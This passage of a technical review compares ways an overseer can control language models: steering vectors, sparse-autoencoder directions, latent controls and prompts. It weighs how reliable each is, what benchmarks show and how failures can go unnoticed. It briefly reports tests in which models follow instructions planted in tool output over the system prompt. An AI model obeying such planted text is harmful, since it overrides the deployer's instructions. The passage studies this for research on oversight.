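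$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big]$$

While the model writes, the program adds $v$ at the same layer for every new token:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. At $\alpha = 1$, steering adds the average difference once, and a negative value should make the model more patient. The procedure takes 500 short runs of the model and no training.

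Each pair of prompts is meant to specify the intended meaning, but the two prompts usually differ in more than one way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives an example for formality, in which one prompt asks for a professional email about the quarter's results and the other asks for a text message to a friend about the same quarter. The difference between them also includes the change from email to text message and from colleague to friend. Averaging over many pairs removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair.

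The designer also has to choose which activations to record. The common options listed in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) are to use the prompt, the answer or both, and to take either the last token or the average over all tokens.

### Directions found without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions without any contrasting pairs. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

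$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(Wh + b), \qquad h \approx Dz$$

Training determines $W$, $b$ and $D$. TopK keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $D$ is a direction in activation space. A person can read the texts for which one entry of $z$ is large, name that entry, and steer by adding the corresponding column of $D$ in place of $v$.

Sparsity is an extra assumption about structure, so it might have fixed what the directions mean. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines success as two independent trainings giving nearly the same directions and codes, apart from their order and sign. In practice, independent trainings don't meet this standard. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed and found that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 131,000 features each, trained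 on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of them. The TopK version depended more on the seed than an older version that penalises large values in the codes.

The directions also depend on the size of the SAE. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that directions from a large SAE are often combinations of directions from a smaller one. A name such as "formal" therefore applies only to a direction in one particular SAE, and an overseer who retrains the SAE has to name its directions again.

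### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that vectors from contrasting pairs aren't unique either. Let $o$ be the model's logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each token. For a small push, the change in the logits is roughly linear:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J(x)\,v$$

The matrix $J(x)$, called the Jacobian, records how much each logit changes per unit of change in each activation. Its null space contains every vector $v_0$ with $J(x)v_0 = 0$. Adding such a vector to $v$ makes no difference, because

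$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)v + J(x)v_0 = J(x)v$$

Suppose a model had three activations and its logits depended only on the first two. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) would steer it identically, although they point in very different directions.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that a real model has a null space. Llama has far more logits than activations at any one layer, so the dimensions alone don't guarantee one. And since $J$ changes with the prompt $x$, a vector is harmless on every prompt only if it lies in the null space for every prompt.

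Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, making each vector from 50 pairs. In one test, they compared texts generated with $v$ alone to texts generated with $v$ plus a random vector at right angles to it, using 100 new prompts. In another, they compared $v$ with the first principal component of the activations for the same pairs, which is the direction in which those activations vary most. Automatic classifiers scored the texts. The effect sizes below are Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They treat anything under 0.2 as negligible.

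| Trait and model | Effect of adding a random vector | Cosine between the two methods' vectors | Effect of switching method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, Llama | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Formality, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Politeness, Llama | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Politeness, Qwen | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.10 | −0.54 | 0.19 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.09 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
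| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.09 | −0.32 | −0.10 |
| Agreeableness, Llama | 0.19 | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| Agreeableness, Qwen | 0.16 | 0.24 | −0.02 |

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. The vectors from the two methods mostly pointed in very different directions, yet the scores hardly differed. Another 50 random vectors per trait had an average effect of between 0.08 and 0.29.

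### Do these tests show what they seem to?

If a random addition leaves the politeness score unchanged, the original vector's effect may be intact, or the vector may have no effect on politeness at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and they plot scores at strengths from 0 to 3. But all their effect sizes compare one steered model with another, never with an unsteered model.

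The comparison of methods makes the second explanation look likely. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method could have returned the opposite vector. If a vector makes text more positive, its opposite should make text more negative, so the scores should depend heavily on which one the software returned. For sentiment in Llama, the two methods' vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54), yet the scores barely differed. The simplest explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much.

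One result contradicts the claim of equivalence. When Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the kind of prompt, adding a random vector changed truthfulness and agreeableness by $d \approx 0.7$ on prompts like those used to make the vector. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise should make $d$ smaller, because it increases the standard deviation, the denominator of $d$.

The evidence for a large null space is also indirect. Venkatesh and Kurapath didn't measure the Jacobian. They recorded activations for 200 prompts, counted the directions along which these varied noticeably, and treated the rest as the null space. They found 57 to 63 such directions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. But 200 points can vary along at most 199 directions. At least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 90 per cent of Qwen's 2,048 would have looked empty whatever the model did with them. (The published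 shares, about 94 and 86 to 88 per cent, are below even these minimums. They match a division by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions.)

Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two spaces coincide, and there is now good reason to think they don't. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can still have a large effect. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that the directions that stand out in an average Jacobian can account for almost all of the variation in activations or almost none. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) compared the 15 directions of greatest variation with the 15 to which a model's output was most sensitive. The two sets overlapped about as little as two random sets would, with an average cosine of 0.077.

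Venkatesh and Kurapath's own logits are a more direct test. The random vector in this experiment had the same length as $v$. If it lay in the null space, adding it would not change the logits, but it moved them 54 to 105 per cent as far as $v$ did.

They emphasise instead that this movement was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the gap between steering with $v$ and steering with an unrelated random vector. We would expect roughly that ratio from geometry alone, because $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ are one vector length apart, while $v$ and an unrelated vector of the same length are about $\sqrt 2$ lengths apart. If every direction moved the logits equally, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$.

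A more basic weakness of the random test is that even a unique politeness vector would pass it. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ with any given direction. If one direction alone controlled politeness, a random vector of the same length as $v$ would add or remove only about 1.6 per cent of the effect. The test only confirms that most directions have little to do with politeness.

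A small, deliberately chosen change to a steering vector can do much more, and can even reverse the vector's effect. Azizi and colleagues used second derivatives to find the 15 directions in which changing a vector most alters the model's next token, then removed the part of the vector that lay along them. That part made up 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length, so the new vector had a cosine of at least about 0.97 with the old one. The original was supposed to make Qwen2.5-7B refuse more harmful requests, but it cut refusals from 78 per cent to between 36 and 44 per cent. The corrected vector raised them to between 88 and 98 per cent. Each figure comes from only 50 answers, which a program graded mainly by keywords, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

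### Better evidence that vectors aren't unique

The conclusion may still be right, because Braun's results support it without the missing comparison. Braun made vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, some with an explicit instruction and some with worked examples. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors from each kind of prompt shifted answers in the intended direction on average, compared with no steering, and no kind clearly beat the others.

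But these vectors were interchangeable only on average. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind of prompt were usually easy to steer with the others. On individual questions the agreement was much weaker, and for some pairs of prompt types the effects were negatively correlated. An overseer who swapped one vector for another would get a similar overall success rate but fail on different questions.

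In one test, a steering vector's effect depended strongly on its direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, studied a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with false statements. They compared it with 320 random directions, scaling each until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. None matched the original's average effect of 4.23 on their scale, and 95 per cent stayed below 2.35. They also built 320 vectors by randomly reversing the signs of the pairs used to build the original, and some of these happened to point nearly the same way as the original. The ones closer to the original's direction tended to work better, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Only four beat the original, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it.

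Other experiments with random directions mostly agree. In *Angular Steering* (2025), rotating activations within a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports an exception. Random directions rarely steered successfully at a fixed strength, but when a trained component chose the strength for each context, they rivalled learned directions on six of eleven tasks. In that case, much of the control probably comes from the trained component rather than the direction.

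### Can an overseer live with many vectors?

A vector need not be unique to control a model well. If $v$ and $v + v_0$ have exactly the same effect on every prompt, an overseer can use either one. Non-uniqueness was a problem for the rotated politeness and confidence dials because two models that fitted the data equally well responded differently when someone moved a dial. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly suggests that steering may need only the right group of directions for a concept, while editing a single fact requires the individual direction.

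Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to read the model's activations. Suppose an overseer finds a vector that makes answers more honest, then monitors the model by measuring how far its activations lie along that vector. A component of the vector that has no effect on the output still changes this measurement, so the monitor could report a drop in honesty when nothing relevant has happened. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* found that the random directions that could steer a model didn't reliably detect the concept.

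Venkatesh and Kurapath make the same distinction and call the limitation representational, not functional. That is a fair reading of their theorem, but even a unique vector can control a model badly, and the evidence on control is less reassuring.

### Inputs on which steering backfires

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) showed that the same steering vector can have very different effects on different inputs. For several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made a vector fail. Part of the variation came from irrelevant biases, such as a model's preference for a particular answer letter.

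Braun tried to explain this variation using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set covering a different behaviour. For every test question, Braun measured how steering changed the logit gap between the answer that showed the behaviour and the other answer. Steering backfired if the gap moved the wrong way.

Steering went the wrong way on 29 to 43 per cent of all questions, depending on the kind of prompt used to make the vector. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. On the six behaviours easiest to steer, the gap grew by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, and 10 to 23 per cent of questions went the wrong way. On the six hardest, about half went the wrong way, and some vectors had a negative average effect.

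Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would be unreliable. The first is how closely the differences from individual pairs align with their average, measured by cosine similarity. For example, if 60 per cent of the pairs differ by +1 along some axis and 40 per cent by −1, the average is +0.2. If the effect on each question depends on that question's own difference, adding the average vector has the intended effect on 60 per cent of questions and the opposite effect on the rest.

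Disagreement also shortens the steering vector $v$, because opposing differences cancel. If all the differences have length $L$, their average cosine with $v$ is $\|v\|/L$. For the most steerable behaviours, the differences were about twice as long as $v$, which corresponds to an average cosine of around 0.5. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, which corresponds to an average cosine below 0.25.

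The second measure is how well $v$ separates the two kinds of activation. Braun projected all of them onto the line through the two group averages and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the mean and variance of each group's positions on that line. A large $d'$ means that the groups barely overlap. Behaviours with a higher $d'$ had larger effects and fewer reversals.

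*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between how far apart the two groups' activations were and how well steering worked. Despite the apparent disagreement, this is compatible with Braun's results because the methods differed. The 2025 paper used the distance without dividing by the spread within each group, and it graded how strongly the model's output expressed each trait, whereas Braun compared the logits of two fixed answers. Braun's measures still need a test on longer texts.

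An overseer could use Braun's measures to reject a vector before deploying it, since both need only the activations from the training pairs. The measures are less useful for improving a vector. More data wouldn't help much, because most vectors built from 150 questions already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from 500. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts made the individual activation differences agree much more closely, but steering became no more reliable. Agreement probably reflects how the model represents a behaviour, so raising it artificially doesn't change that representation. Braun notes that the findings are correlations, and they come from one model released in 2023. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction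 represents the behaviour.

More recent models have the same problem. In Luo and colleagues' test on Qwen3-14B, the average effect was large, but for at least 7 of the 128 questions the effect was 1.5 or more in the wrong direction. Reversing the sign of a vector that backfires is not a reliable fix. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues' original refusal vector and its opposite both reduced refusals below the unsteered rate.

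Removing the sensitive directions gave better results than ordinary steering in all 25 tests on written answers, which covered three models and three behaviours. However, when the aim was to get models to contradict misconceptions, ordinary steering made their answers less honest, and removing the sensitive directions reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

Ostrow and colleagues offer a measure that applies directly to cross-input consistency. Let $G_c$ be the Jacobian in context $c$, averaged over later token positions. For a direction $v$, they compute

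$$\rho_c(v) = \frac{\big\|\mathbb{E}_c[G_c v]\big\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\big[\|G_c v\|\big]}$$

The ratio is 1 if a small push along $v$ has the same effect in every context, and close to zero if the effects point in unrelated directions, because they then cancel in the numerator. In four open models, the directions that stood out in the average Jacobian were more consistent by this measure than random ones, which suggests that some directions would make much steadier controls than others. But nobody chose those directions for their meaning, and the measure covers only very small pushes, so it may be a poor guide to steering at the strengths people use.

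### A vector the model never saw in training

Those strengths can be very large. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to turn verbs from present to past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. They first measured how much the activations changed naturally when the prompt contained correct examples of the task instead of scrambled ones. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as this change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. A vector only as long as the natural change had almost no effect, and copying the natural activations into the same layer had almost none either.

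Shih and colleagues chose these two cases because steering worked well in them, so the exact ratios may not be typical. The cases still show that a vector can produce the right answer without recreating the state in which the model normally gives it.

The same researchers also built a case in which an internal edit does work like a setting. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the model's internal record of one part of the state without changing the written text. If the model computes from that record, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80 per cent of cases on one version of the task and 91 per cent on another, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which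 would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards one answer.

Training made the difference, since the model had learned to write this state and use it in the next step. A latent control has a similar advantage. Its decoder turns values of $z$ into text on every training example, so designers know which range of values it can handle. Outside that range the advantage disappears, as it did for Bing and Shao's inverted codes.

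With a steering vector, the overseer uses contrasting pairs to specify the intended meaning before building the control, which an ordinary VAE doesn't allow. But the model wasn't trained to respond to the vector consistently across inputs, or at all. The overseer could train it to do so, much as Samuel and colleagues trained their model to respond to a vector for length. That would require examples of the right response for each setting, as well as the training that steering was meant to avoid.

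## How does prompting compare, and which control works best when measured side by side?

Developers have already trained chat models to follow written instructions, so an overseer who writes a prompt doesn't have to arrange that training. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) remark in *Steering LLMs?* that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair for this reason.

Words also come with a meaning. The rotated dials could mix politeness with confidence because nothing connected them to either idea. The meaning of the word "polite" is much more constrained, since the model learned it from people who used it for politeness. A request for politeness may still produce hedging if polite writers in the training data tended to hedge.

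Anyone can read a prompt. A colleague or auditor who sees the instruction "be polite to customers" knows what the overseer asked for and can object to it, which nobody can do with a vector of 4,096 numbers. They still don't know how the model will respond to it. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews evidence that prompts also affect how the model interprets the task, so details that seem irrelevant to the overseer can change the answer.

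### The same request in other words

The most alarming figures on prompt wording are now out of date. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects several from 2024. In one study, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. In another, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart, and the spread across prompts was slightly larger than for the 7-billion-parameter version.

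Newer tests found smaller effects from rewording prompts. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), models played the participants in behavioural studies, and two rewordings of the whole prompt that kept its content moved scores by up to 13.3 points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in four models on 262 paraphrased questions about whether to deal first with a living subject or an object.

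The tasks differ too much for these numbers to show a trend. The last result also covers only overall rates, so individual answers could have flipped in both directions and cancelled out. Its paraphrases had to keep every detail and the order of the options, while two overseers who wrote down the same wish independently would produce versions that differ much more.

### When the user asks for something else

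A company that deploys a chat model usually puts its instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's messages and is supposed to take priority over them. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the security company HiddenLayer, tested how far models follow this priority in *IH-Benchmark*. In one kind of scenario, the system prompt forbids a word such as "example". The user then either asks the model to say the word or innocently asks for "a couple of examples".

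Across 32 model configurations, the system prompt prevailed in an average of 84.6 per cent of such conflicts. Models did worse, at 69.6 per cent, when the user's request conflicted with an instruction planted in text that a tool returned. Overall scores varied widely between models, from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent. Stricter wording in the system prompt helped only some models.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some of the eight models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. A steering vector raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 per cent, though only on four conflicts about matters such as format and style.

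Judge models, which developers use to grade and select answers, can make this worse. According to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), they tend to prefer an answer that obeys the user and breaks the system prompt. On a set of examples with many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than guessing.

A latent control or a steering vector has an advantage over a prompt because it isn't part of the conversation, so a user can't cancel it with an instruction. A user's request may still influence the text in the opposite direction, and I know of no measurement of which effect would be stronger.

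### Fading over a long conversation

Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests models over 50 turns. Even when the user gave a single instruction at the start, models followed it less and less. When the user added or replaced instructions along the way, accuracy fell by 27 per cent on average between the first turn and the last.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. The proposed cause is that the instruction makes up a shrinking part of the text the model attends to. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models reverted from assigned characters to their default behaviour even in conversations that fitted easily within the context window, so exceeding that window doesn't explain the drift.

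A model's default manner can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models' activations moved away from their usual assistant range in conversations about therapy and philosophy, but hardly at all in coding. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in coding sessions for some models. Session length probably explains much of the difference, since the first study stopped at 15 turns and the main session in the second ran to 9,643 steps.

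In the *ContextEcho* tests, inserting a reminder exchange of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in all 23 models. *Drift No More?* (2025) finds that drift levels off and that reminding the model of its goal lowers the level it reaches. A program can add a steering vector at every token, so the vector doesn't shrink as a share of the context. Whether its effect lasts longer than a prompt's is unknown, because the comparisons below all use short exchanges.

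### AxBench and the case for sparse autoencoders

*AxBench* (2025) compares methods on 500 concepts, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method has to work a concept, such as baseball, into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judges every answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept is there ($C$), whether the answer relates to the instruction ($I$), and whether it is fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

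$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three component scores is zero. For example, a fluent, relevant answer scores 1.5 with only a trace of baseball and 0 with none.

| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains an edit to the activations within a small subspace | 0.741 |
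| LoRA | Trains small additional weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single steering direction | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Averages the differences between contrasting texts | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses a direction that already has a label | 0.165 |

Prompting clearly won, though it got less than half the possible marks. The judge's scores are rough. They had a correlation of 0.58 with those of five human raters, who agreed with one another about equally well (0.57). That is enough to distinguish 0.894 from 0.165 over hundreds of concepts, but a single score is weak evidence about any one answer.

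Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the sparse autoencoder's directions were better than their labels, which a language model had written. Instead of those labels, they used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own posts. They looked for directions that were active on posts with a certain tag and quiet on others, dropped those that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches per site. They also tuned the steering strength for each direction separately, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

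On tags from several of the sites, steering the 9-billion-parameter model now scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Prompting also improved with these simpler labels and still scored higher. The researchers call steering with these features "controlled damage" to a model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

The rebuttal is convincing about labels but less so about control, because the concepts differed from AxBench's and the procedure chose them for having a good match in the autoencoder. An overseer, by contrast, starts with a concept and may find that no direction fits it.

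### Broad traits and exact words

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts concepts from personality, sentiment and language features by how specific they are, which AxBench doesn't do. At the broadest level, the target might be to sound autonomous. The middle level adds a manner, such as presenting decisions as one's own free choice. The finest level requires a particular expression, here the word "self-authored".

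There are eight targets per level in each of the three domains. The steering methods could learn from 70 pairs of answers per target, and a judge scored new answers from 0 to 4 on the same three points as in AxBench. These are harmonic means, averaged over the three domains and three models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B):

| Method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact expression |
|---|---|---|---|
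| No control | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| DiffMean | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS (a trained steering vector) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad traits, steering does as well as a plain prompt. RePS scored higher than the prompt with examples on expressing the trait (2.97 against 2.82), but lost that lead because its answers were weaker. At the finest level, DiffMean almost never worked. This is to be expected, since a prompt can quote the exact word required, while a vector has to make that word likelier without disturbing the rest.

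The plain prompt is a somewhat weak baseline, given that the steering methods had 70 pairs to learn from. They did worse at every level than a prompt with just three pairs.

### Teaching a vector to imitate a prompt

A prompt works by changing activations, like everything else a model reads. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, therefore measured what it changes. They let a model answer with an instruction in place, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. For token $i$, the prompt's effect on the activations is

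$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

The effect was strong on some tokens and barely present on others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere, which may be one reason why it damages text. Heyman and Vandeputte replaced the fixed strength with one that depends on the token's own activations:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \alpha \max(0,\; w \cdot h_i + b)\, v$$

Training sets $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The strongest version, A-PSR, does this at every layer. For personality traits, training used only answers in which the prompt had worked.

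On AxBench, A-PSR scored higher than prompting with both models, 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger and 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller, though its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant. At equal coherence, it also scored higher than prompting at bringing out three personality traits, narrowly in two Llama models and by 83.9 to 71.6 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Steering worked less well for format instructions, such as how many sections to write. A single vector can't take the number as an input, so "two sections" and "three sections" would need different vectors. The table gives the percentage of format instructions followed. For this test, the steering was trained to reproduce the prompted answers rather than the activations.

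| Model | Prompt | A-PSR | Prompt plus single-layer steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

The combination did best by a wide margin, but it lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. An overseer can therefore use two kinds of control together, which gave the strongest result in any of these comparisons.

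Imitation is a limited way to convey meaning, though, because the vector is trained on what the model did when it read the instruction. If the model misunderstood the instruction and the judge missed it, the vector will reproduce the misunderstanding.

### What steering damages

A-PSR's lead on AxBench shrinks in importance once the side effects come in. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, put 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, through a much wider set of tests on the same two Gemma-2 models. Besides the presence of the concept, they measured eleven things that steering might disturb:

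- the relevance and fluency of answers
- language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics and the following of precise instructions
- unsafe answers to harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones
- truthfulness, and two measures of social bias

For each measure $j$, they computed the loss $D_j$ relative to the uncontrolled model, as a fraction of the measure's range, and averaged:

$$\text{damage} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} D_j$$

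With the 9-billion-parameter model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 and did 0.12 damage, meaning an average loss of 12 percentage points on each measure. More generally, stronger steering did more damage. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept better than prompting also did more damage.

Weighting the eleven measures equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues also tried a million random weightings. In over 99.8 per cent of them, no method beat prompting on both counts. That figure fell to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger when they put nearly all the weight on a few measures. Someone who wants as much of the concept as possible, and can accept the damage, would still do better with A-PSR. Steering also lets the user adjust its strength gradually, which a prompt does not.

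They also built the controls in English and tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These results are for the smaller model. Gains and losses are in points out of 2.

| Method | Concept gain: English → other languages | Relevance lost: English → other languages | Share of overall gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 100% |
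| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.32 → 0.56 | 66% |
| DiffMean | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 46% |

DiffMean added as much of the concept as before, but its answers strayed more than twice as far from the question. A test that measured only the concept's presence would have made the control appear to transfer perfectly. The first two rows also show that wording matters. Both prompts are meant to produce the same concept, but the cruder one reduced relevance almost three times as much in English.

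Gemma-2 dates from 2024, and newer models may well give different results. On AxBench, prompting improved more than A-PSR did with the larger model. Prompting may therefore become more competitive as models get better at following instructions, though two model sizes are weak evidence for that trend.

### Where are the latent controls?

These benchmarks compare prompting, fine-tuning, and edits to a trained model's activations. None includes a latent control of the kind a VAE learns. Sparse autoencoders have latent variables, but the language model never learns to generate text from them.

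The closest thing to a direct comparison is Samuel and colleagues' length control, which clearly beat asking for a length in the prompt. But its control variable wasn't strictly latent, and language models are bad at producing a requested length, so the result is weak evidence that a control would also beat prompting for a quality like tact.

For other qualities there are only separate studies. Hu and Li's best model produced the requested sentiment 96.3 per cent of the time, but this figure is barely comparable with prompting's score of 0.894 out of 2 on AxBench. Sentiment has two values, so guessing gets half of them right, whereas a random answer will hardly ever mention a given AxBench concept. Hu and Li's figure also doesn't measure whether the text answered a question. A model that got the concept right 96 per cent of the time and was otherwise perfect would score 1.92 on AxBench, but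 it would score 0.96 if half its answers were also irrelevant.

The same method on the same model can score very differently on different tests. DiffMean on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.322 out of 2 (16 per cent) on AxBench and 3.00 out of 4 (75 per cent) on Xu and colleagues' broad traits. Part of the reason is that the model already scored 30 per cent on the broad traits without any control.

The separate studies support two modest conclusions. A trained control can work well for a simple quality that someone has labelled. Training also helps steering, since Yang and colleagues found better trade-offs for methods that learned their interventions than for those that only extracted a direction. We can't tell from either finding how an unlabelled latent variable would compare with a good prompt, and the burden of proof is on those who favour the latent variable.

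### Producing a trait and conveying an intention

All these tests measure whether a named trait appears in the text, but an overseer usually wants more than that. Suppose a clinic wants its assistant to be reassuring, and the assistant warmly tells a patient who writes about chest pain that there is nothing to worry about. This answer could get full marks on AxBench's scale because it is reassuring, fluent, and about chest pain. The relevance judge considers only the topic and is instructed to disregard how informative the answer is.

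The clinic intended the assistant to reassure people when the facts allow it. The benchmark's prompts instruct the model to bring in the concept even where it seems out of context, which is nearly the opposite. A method that left the concept out where it didn't fit would lose points, even though most overseers would want it left out.

A prompt can at least state exceptions, such as that chest pain is an emergency or that the assistant must not guess at a diagnosis. But *Instruction Capacity* (2026) summarises evidence that models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions grows. If a model followed each of ten instructions 95 per cent of the time, independently, it would follow all ten in only about 60 per cent of its answers.

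A fixed steering vector can't include exceptions, so it pushes the model towards reassurance by the same amount whether the patient has a cold or a heart attack. A latent variable with hundreds of dimensions might be able to represent everything the clinic intends, but the clinic would need to find the right setting and couldn't check it by reading it.

The benchmarks favour prompting in that every target has a name or description, while latent controls are most appealing for qualities that are easier to show than to define. But a prompt can also include examples. Adding three raised prompting's average score at every level of Xu and colleagues' test, so a latent control that learns from examples would have to beat a prompt that includes them.

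## How can an overseer test what a control really does?

An overseer needs a control that does more than work most of the time. A third party should be able to read its setting, as anyone can read a prompt, and check its effect. The control should keep working after a developer retrains the model, and somebody should notice if it fails.

| | Prompt | Steering vector | Latent control |
|---|---|---|---|
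| Can a third party read it? | Yes, though the model may respond to it differently | No, but they can read the examples behind it | Only if someone has named and tested the setting |
| Can someone check its effect? | Yes, but rewording changes several things at once | Yes, at each strength | Yes, with the input held fixed |
| Does it survive retraining? | The words do, but the model's response may change | Partly, and the same examples can produce a new one | Unknown, and training without $z$ does nothing to preserve it |
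| Will someone notice a failure? | Often, by comparing the text with the instruction | Less easily, since the vector states no aim | Least easily, since a decoder that ignores $z$ still writes fluent text |

The last row is the most worrying for latent controls because the settings appeared to work when they didn't, both in Kim and Kim's collapsed system and in Bing and Shao's classifier inversion.

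### What the metrics of collapse miss

The check that takes the least computation is whether $z$ carries any information, which a tester can measure without generating text. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) compares the usual measures. For each input, the encoder gives every dimension of $z$ a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which the measures use in different ways.

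| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | The encoder's distribution differs from the prior | It can stay large because of $\sigma$, even if $\mu$ barely varies between inputs |
| Active units | The variance of $\mu$ across the data exceeds 0.01 | It depends on the scale of $z$ and ignores the shape of the distribution |
| Entropy of $\mu$ | How unpredictable $\mu$ is, including its shape | It can be low for a useful switch with two narrow positions |
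| Mutual information | How much a sampled $z$ reveals about the input | It doesn't show what the information is about |

The measures are closely related. If $\sigma$ is the same for every input, the mutual information between the input $x$ and one dimension of $z$ has an upper limit:

$$I(x; z) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

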